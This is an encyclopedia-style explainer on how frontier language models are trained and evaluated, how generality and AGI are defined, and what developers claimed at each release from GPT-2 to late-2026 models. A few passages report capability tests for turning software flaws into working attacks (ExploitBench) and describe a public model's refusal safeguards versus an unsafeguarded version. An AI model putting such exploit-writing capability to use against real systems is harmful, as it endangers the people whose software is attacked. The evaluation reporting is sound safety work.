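# General capabilities of frontier language models in writing, coding, mathematics and planning

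## How frontier language models are built, and what a generation is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models at a given date. At the end of 2026, the best-known frontier models come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same model can draft a letter, repair a program, prove a theorem, or plan a long job and carry it out. This range makes frontier models useful but also hard to assess, because a claim about what a model can do may depend on how its developer trained it, which settings a tester chose and how many tries the model had.

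### From predicting text to following instructions

Models read and write tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". English has roughly four tokens for every three words, and companies charge by the token. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its most capable public model for technical work at $40 per million tokens of output, so generating a 300-word letter costs about 1.6 cents.

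The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the function again.

Pretraining, the first and longest training stage, sets the parameters. For the passage "The capital of France is", the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, "Paris", and computes a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is 1.39 at a probability of 0.25 and 0.11 at 0.9. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a collection that can run to trillions of tokens. A textbook line that begins "17 × 24 =" continues with 408, and the most reliable way to predict such lines in general is to multiply. A big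 enough collection also holds programs, proofs, quarrels and travel plans, so this single objective rewards many skills. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among the pretraining data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which imitates text fluently but is a poor assistant. If asked how long to boil an egg, it may continue with three more questions about eggs, since web pages with one question often hold a list of them. Developers call everything they do after this point post-training. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, keeps the next-token penalty but applies it to pairs of a prompt and a good response. After training on enough of these pairs, the model responds to the egg question with an answer.

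Developers next train the model on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt, such as two explanations of a tax form, and mark the one they prefer. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these choices by scoring each answer. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A later and simpler method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, without a scoring model.

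Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the published recipe of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, and used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The small amount of data suggests that post-training mostly redirects abilities the model already has, though size alone doesn't prove this.

### Checkable answers and reasoning models

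Human preference is a weak guide to hard problems, because a person comparing two long proofs may favour the one that sounds more confident. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a fixed rule instead of a person to score them. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts dates, the model might make eight attempts, of which two pass a set of software tests. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0. A common form of the update subtracts the average, here 0.25, so each passing attempt counts +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, and training makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely. If all eight had passed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Olmo 3's developers therefore threw out prompts that the model already passed too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3.

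This method requires an automatic way to check the model's output. Code has tests, and mathematics has answer keys and proof checkers. Short stories have no equivalent check, so the method improves writing only through skills that carry over from other tasks.

The method also produced reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can do little work on a hard problem if it must answer at once. If it can write out steps, it can multiply 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and each result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next step. Earlier models would do some of this if a user asked for steps. Reasoning models are trained with rewards for whole attempts that end in an accepted answer, so habits that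 help, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake, become more common. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and a curated set of good solutions to mathematics problems.

A reasoning model is the same kind of system as other language models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of training for the base model: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the developers then fine-tuned this base on written-out reasoning before developing it into two models, one that reasons at length and one that just follows instructions. They kept the fine-tuning step for both because it improved the instruction-following model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

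Commercial products make this distinction even less clear, because one product can use different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025, could answer quickly or reason at length depending on the request, according to 9to5Mac. Claude Fable 5 has five levels of reasoning effort, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Higher settings can cost more. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports paying OpenAI's newest model's charges of 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max" for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

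### How a text predictor acts

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that a surrounding program runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and choose each next step based on the results. The program first gives the model a description of the tools. When the model's output contains a command in the agreed format, the program executes it, adds the result to the end of the text and runs the model again to generate more tokens.

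Suppose the model is fixing an online shop that charges tax twice. It writes a command to search the code for "tax", and the program returns the matching lines. The model opens a file, edits it and runs the shop's tests, and two fail. The program adds the error messages to the text the model predicts from, so its next edit can respond to them. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a command. The model still predicts text in the same way, but some of its predictions now change files, and the changes come back as input.

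Long jobs can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a window of up to a million tokens. When the window fills, the model usually summarizes its own work, and each summary can omit why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an alternative in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier windows. Developers also let one model direct others. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Fable 5.2 ran engineering work for days and could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each a separate run of a model assigned part of the job.

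### Generations

A model generation is a set of models from about the same time that share a change in scale or training method over their predecessors. The table gives announcement dates, which can precede general access by weeks. For example, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and opened it to everyone on 13 October.

| Date | Models | Training change, or the developer's account of it |
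|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Pretraining only, on web text, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | The same objective with 175 billion parameters and far more text |
| January and November 2022 | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | Instruction tuning with human preferences |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Pretraining on a scale that OpenAI kept secret; images as well as text for input; preference training |
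| September 2024 | o1-preview | Reinforcement learning that rewards a long working before the answer |
| August to November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Reinforcement learning on theorem proving and multi-step problems (Google); quick answers and reasoning under one name (OpenAI) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic disclosed neither training data nor methods |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment; targeted training for professional work |
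| September and October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | Google's stated aims: coding, knowledge work, cyber defence and long tasks |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Upgrades to the 2026 models, at lower prices |

The early rows differ mainly in scale and the later ones in post-training. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described the same shift, according to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Pretraining still matters, however. OpenAI lists it first among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's improvement, and Fast Company Middle East reported that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research executive, said there were more than 100,000 processors behind the model.

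The rows are less certain than they look, because outsiders see product names while only the developers know the training runs. A model with a new version number may be based on an older model. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro says it "is based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data. Version numbers also don't rank models by capability. Anthropic markets Fable 5.2 as more capable in technical fields than Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the same number to two models, a large one for hard projects and a cheaper one for everyday work.

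One model can also have two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable adds safeguards against misuse. When those safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers it, so a reply labelled "Fable 5.2" may come from a different model. Even a full name and number can refer to more than one version. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its chat product differs slightly from the one it offers to programmers.

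### What a test score depends on

Most comparisons between models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. A score depends on both the model and its test setup, meaning the software, instructions and tools used during the evaluation.

The test setup can affect a score more than the choice of model. TechRepublic reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% by itself and 100% after the chipmaker Nvidia added memory and tools. Developers routinely make smaller changes to the setup. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on the same test with its own software and two changed settings, which it says do not specifically target the test. It also publishes each model's best score at any effort level. In Anthropic's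 comparison on one cybersecurity benchmark, even the tasks differ between companies, so the scores are barely comparable.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks with an index based on leaderboard scores. Twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The rate was only somewhat higher for older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two. Saturation can be good news, since a valid test that every leading model passes marks a task as solved, but it makes models harder to compare over time. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that reports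 on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score, and that a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning. As a result, no single test is useful for comparing models all the way from GPT-2 to GPT-6.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to detect. A model that has seen an answer in training can repeat it without having the skill the test is meant to measure, and outsiders can't check training data that a company keeps secret. One defence is to write new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI worried that its models had read about the old flaws in the test, so it built a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%, though Astra still scored higher. Memorization may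 explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

### One attempt and several

A model picks tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 88.0% with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 55.9% and 68.7%.

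If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task and every attempt were independent, it would solve 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, of the tasks within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. It failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts, and a fifth would probably not have helped much. By comparison, Astra's first-attempt failures were mostly due to chance.

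The right measure of a model's ability depends on how the model is used. Someone with an automatic check can run four attempts and keep one that passes. There is no such check for a letter to a client, so the user has to read all four drafts or trust the first. An unattended agent has to be more reliable at each step, because one bad step can spoil the rest. If a job has twenty independent steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it finishes without an error in 36% of runs.

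A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Astra got a perfect score on the original ExploitBench when OpenAI tested it without the safeguards it puts on the public product. At launch, the public version refused to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw, no matter how often a user asked.

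## What counts as a general capability

A general capability is an ability that one model shows across many kinds of task without being retrained for each. A system's generality is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, as Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026.

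The number of kinds of task a system can do depends on how someone describes the tasks. A language model does one task if its work is described as predicting the next token, and thousands if each kind of request people make counts as a task. Counting the industries a system serves also gives odd results, because basic encryption software then looks more general than almost anything else. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) measures generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that measure, encryption software does two tasks, encrypting and decrypting, and a language model does a great many.

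### The European Union's legal definition

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting the model and summarizing its training data. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into other products. The Act doesn't define "significant", but under one of its explanatory recitals, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count.

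The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose this measure because developers can easily estimate it, but calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and therefore allows exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it produces text and its training took 10²⁴ operations.

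ESM3 is a harder case. It fills in missing parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) notes that even ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and took about ten times the threshold amount of computation. The model can predict a protein's shape, label its function and design new proteins, with little retraining for each task. But it cannot read or write human language, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" as out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way, but they think it should, because the model could make biological weapons easier to develop. The Act leaves open whether many tasks within one field count as a wide range.

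Frontier language models pass the EU's test easily, so it can't be used to rank them or to identify a skill that one of them lacks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most legal definitions elsewhere describe what a model produces, and that few address generality.

An alternative is to test the model directly. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes tests in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's level in each area is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The study sets no pass mark and leaves planning out of the four areas, though planning is on its longer list of fourteen abilities.

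### Ten areas of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring method is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from the results of many different tests. The paper divides 100 points equally among ten areas and scores two models.

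| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score is a poor guide to these four skills. Writing ability is worth 3 points, and GPT-4 already had all of them. Planning is worth 1, and coding has no area of its own. The mathematics area stops at calculus, so a model that proves new theorems can't score higher there than GPT-5 did. The scale measures how much of an educated adult's range a model covers, so abilities beyond that range add no points.

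Under the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system could score 90% overall but 0 for storing new memories. Such a system would have a form of amnesia and need to be given the same information again every day. For this reason, they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also warn that workarounds can hide such a gap and create what they call an illusion of generality. For example, a programmer might paste an entire codebase into the context window because the model can't remember it from the day before.

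That label is too strong for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Its searchable notes are stored outside its parameters, but if the model retains a user's instructions throughout a week-long job, the user may not care where it kept them.

### Breadth and reliability across tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop "intelligence" from evaluation altogether and measure how broadly and dependably a model performs. Their basic definition is an average:

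E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the mix of tasks. The average score depends heavily on the mix. A model that succeeds on 95% of letters and 30% of proofs averages 62.5% if the two are equally common, and 88.5% if nine tasks in ten are letters.

An average also hides where the failures fall. Take six tasks with difficulties from 1 to 6. One model solves the three easiest and another solves the three hardest. Both average 50%, but nobody would use them for the same work. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and calculate the spread of the curve. For separate tasks, their formula becomes

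S² = Σ(h − h̄)²ψ(h)

where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks solved. They define generality as 1/S, so a narrow spread counts as more general.

1/S is not a usable score. In this case, it gives both models a generality of 0.71 (S² = 2), so it does not distinguish them, and it gives a third model that solves all six tasks only 0.24 (S² = 17.5). The curve is still worth plotting because it shows which model fails on easy tasks.

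Dhar and colleagues also imagine engineers building sports robots. One engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another prepares a robot for all three sports, and it can play them all. This is a good argument for breadth, but the second robot had practised polo, so its success doesn't show how it would do at a fourth sport.

### Four requirements

These definitions combine four requirements: breadth of tasks, a single model without retraining, reliability, and success on tasks unlike those in training. A system can meet some of them and fail others.

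A strong chess engine reliably beats the best human players, handles positions no one has reached before, and needs no retraining between games. It lacks only breadth, since it can't do other tasks such as writing a letter.

A company could cover contracts, code and geometry by fine-tuning a separate copy of a model for each, but no single copy would be general. Claims about a developer's progress can blur the difference between what one model can do and what several can do together. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but only the translation is evidence of what Astra can do.

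A model's apparent ability can depend greatly on the success rate required. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a required success rate of 50%, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

Contamination makes the last requirement the hardest to test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that exams such as the bar exam don't show whether a model is recalling or learning flexibly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing models with rephrased or similar new questions. For example, if Janet has 32 pens and buys six bags of nine and two bags of six, she has 98 pens. If the question is changed from six bags of nine to seven, the answer is 107, and a model that still answers 98 has probably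 memorized the original.

Passing the reworded question is weaker evidence than failing it, because the model may have practised thousands of similar sums. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by putting a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal as well as reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

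### Writing, coding, mathematics and planning

Writing means producing prose that suits a reader and a purpose, whether it is a short story or a letter to a landlord. Coding means creating or changing software so that it does what someone asked. It includes finding bugs in existing programs. Mathematics includes solving problems that have a definite answer and writing proofs, where the argument is the result.

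Planning means choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal within constraints, and revising them when something goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues test the first part with a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London has to come second, and Bucharest has to come last because of the meeting. Each flight day counts in both cities, so the traveller spends days 1–7 in Reykjavik, 7–10 in London and 10–14 in Bucharest. An agent carrying out this plan would also have to revise it if the airline cancelled the day 7 flight.

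Real tasks usually need several of these skills. A long proof needs a plan for which intermediate results to establish first, and a proof that a computer can check is a kind of code. A program needs clear names and comments so that other people can maintain it. This overlap makes failures hard to interpret. A model that gives a wrong total for a ten-page contract may have added badly or may have missed a clause. When Burden and colleagues measure one ability at a given level, they discard any question that demands more than that level of another ability. A test of simple arithmetic would therefore exclude the contract question. Overlap also doesn't guarantee transfer, where training on one skill improves another. Separate experiments are needed to establish that.

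### Are the models of late 2026 general?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says AGI arrived years earlier. He told Musser that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that users can ask a language model for an open-ended range of things.

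*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) set a stricter standard, requiring an AI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met the standard. From one prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. It also read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects.

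For his third test, Mollick asked Fable to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was "accurate and joyless" and the second was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. These tests are good evidence of breadth in one model, and the keyboard is some evidence of success on unfamiliar tasks. The tests are weak evidence of reliability, because Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and stopped the business before it had a customer.

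Some sceptics look for a different kind of ability. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, instead of needing the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how a model acquired its skills, so it is compatible with Mollick's view of what Fable can do.

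Labeling systems as either general or not makes the dispute worse. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading AI systems by level of performance and classing them separately as narrow or general, but they didn't say how many tasks a general system must perform. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task. People with different definitions of AGI would keep disagreeing however capable the models became, so the claim in the 虎嗅网 article that their disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived doesn't follow.

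The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Her objection to a single all-purpose intelligence doesn't rule out a model that writes, codes, proves theorems and plans well by using many separate abilities. Whether such a model's scores point to one general factor is a statistical question.

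## What developers reported at each release, from GPT-2 to GPT-6

The first evidence about a new model nearly always comes from the company that built it, which releases the model with a paper or an announcement containing test scores, sample outputs and some account of the training. Read in order, these documents show roughly when models became able to do each kind of task. They have gradually become less like research papers and more like advertising, so the later ones need more careful reading.

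### GPT-2 and tasks it had not practised

In 2019, researchers who wanted a program to translate or summarize usually trained it on thousands of examples of that one task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) thought a language model might learn such tasks from ordinary web pages, because people demonstrate them there unintentionally. For example, one page in their collection quoted someone who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum", and a model that can predict the end of that passage has learned a little about translation.

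OpenAI collected about 8 million documents by following links that Reddit users had rated well, and trained GPT-2 to predict the text. It then tested the model on tasks without further training (zero-shot testing), so the prompt alone had to convey the task. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, while three random sentences from the article scored 21.0. Without "TL;DR:" the score fell to 15.0, so the cue did make the model summarize, though badly.

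GPT-2 did better at reading comprehension. It scored 55, compared with about 89 for people, and equalled or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Some of its score came from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. It answered 4.1% of general factual questions correctly. Radford tried 100 of them under the same conditions and got 14 right.

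The paper calls this performance "far from use-able" in practice. It was new, however, for one model to attempt all these tasks without training for any of them. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described the abilities as "rudimentary" and said the company would withhold the full model for fear of misuse. OpenAI released a much smaller model instead, so outsiders could not at first check the main results themselves.

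### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used it to study in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern. The parameters stay fixed, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

One task Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 was to remove stray symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". With only an instruction, GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles. One example raised that to 45%, and a hundred examples to 67%. Web pages are unlikely to contain many such puzzles, so they took the rise as evidence that the model was learning the task from the prompt. But they left open whether in-context learning in general teaches a model something new or helps it recognize a pattern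 from training. GPT-3 could almost never correct a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right but about 10% of five-digit ones. Only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training data, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one. Both findings suggest that it was calculating, imperfectly, rather than recalling memorized answers.

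The best-known result concerned writing. Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com. They had each of several models write articles of about 200 words, giving it three sample articles and a title each time. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the United States saw the titles followed by either the real article or the model's, and rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". To check that people were paying attention, the researchers had another group judge articles from a deliberately bad model.

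People correctly identified the bad model's articles as machine-written 86% of the time, excluding "I don't know" answers. Their accuracy was 76% for the smallest model of the same design as GPT-3 and 52% for GPT-3 itself, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. In a second test, which used Reuters stories of around 500 words, accuracy for GPT-3 was again 52%.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate the surface features of a short news story. It is little evidence of whether the stories were any good, since the readers were members of the public who had no reason to check facts. The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of judgements on it were correct. It describes a group leaving in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that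 year.

### InstructGPT and plain requests

To get good work from GPT-3, a user had to write a prompt that the right answer would naturally follow, when most people would rather just ask for what they wanted. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, then used this work to tune GPT-3 with the preference training described earlier. The researchers then had the contractors compare models on requests from customers whose data had been kept out of training.

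The contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when the original had helpful examples in its prompt. Nearly half the customer requests in the data were for new text. The paper's example of such a request asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The comparison therefore partly measures writing, although the contractors also rewarded obedience and accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, the tuned model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original.

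Most of the judges had also supplied the preferences used to train InstructGPT, but a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. The choice of test requests is a stronger objection. They came mainly from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT, and customers had seldom sent plain instructions to ordinary GPT-3. The test therefore favored InstructGPT, though it also reflected what people turned out to want.

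In 2022, tuning made the model better at some tasks but lowered its scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage of training.

### GPT-4 and the human exams

With OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began comparing its models with people on a large scale. It gave GPT-4 more than thirty exams that people take, from the bar exam to a sommelier's theory paper, and estimated what share of human candidates it would have beaten. Some questions came with images, which GPT-4 could also read. These are some of the estimated percentiles:

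| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 10th | 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 80th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 0th–7th | 43rd–59th |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP English Language | 14th–44th | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |

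OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. If some of an exam's questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI also scored the model with those questions removed and reported the lower of the two scores. GPT-4 did as well on multiple-choice questions before preference training as after it, so its exam knowledge came mainly from pretraining.

The last three rows show that scores on the writing and English exams stayed the same, while the law and mathematics results improved greatly. Yet people who compared answers to 5,214 real user prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, preferred GPT-4's to its predecessor's 70% of the time. GPT-4's answers had improved in ways that the essay grades didn't reflect, perhaps because users care more about correct information.

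Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of the widely reported bar exam percentile. OpenAI had documented the method behind most of its percentiles but not this one, and the body that writes the exam does not publish any. The closest match was a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so the same score ranks higher among them. On the July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

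Martínez then used official averages and an assumed bell curve of scores to estimate that GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time. To compare it with lawyers, he excluded everyone who failed. The paper gives GPT-4's percentile in this group as the 45th in one place and the 48th in another. As a rough check, if 62 of 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 30 of those 62 fail, then 32 of the 70 who pass score below it, or 46%. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed, which fits its flat results on the English exams.

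The researchers who first ran the bar exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200 but questioned how they had graded the essays. His point about February candidates seems right if OpenAI used the chart as its source, which nobody outside the company can confirm. The score still rose from 213 to 298 between models, but the "top 10%" ranking depended as much on the comparison group as on the model's performance.

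### o1 and longer working

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a different kind of improvement. The accuracy of o1 on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and when the finished model spent longer on each question. OpenAI plotted accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each similar gain took several times as much computation as the last.

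On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a separate scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. o1 also outscored people with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer difficult science questions. The company noted that this didn't make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

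The release page also reports a test in which OpenAI's human trainers compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1 that it released to the public. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks. Working longer helped on tasks where an answer could be right or wrong, and OpenAI said the model did not suit every use.

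### Computer use and long tasks

By 2026, developers were presenting their models as able to take over whole jobs. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it told users they could give the model a "messy, multi-part task" and trust it to plan the work, use tools and check the result, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5*. OpenAI reported that the model scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its graphical interface. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*.

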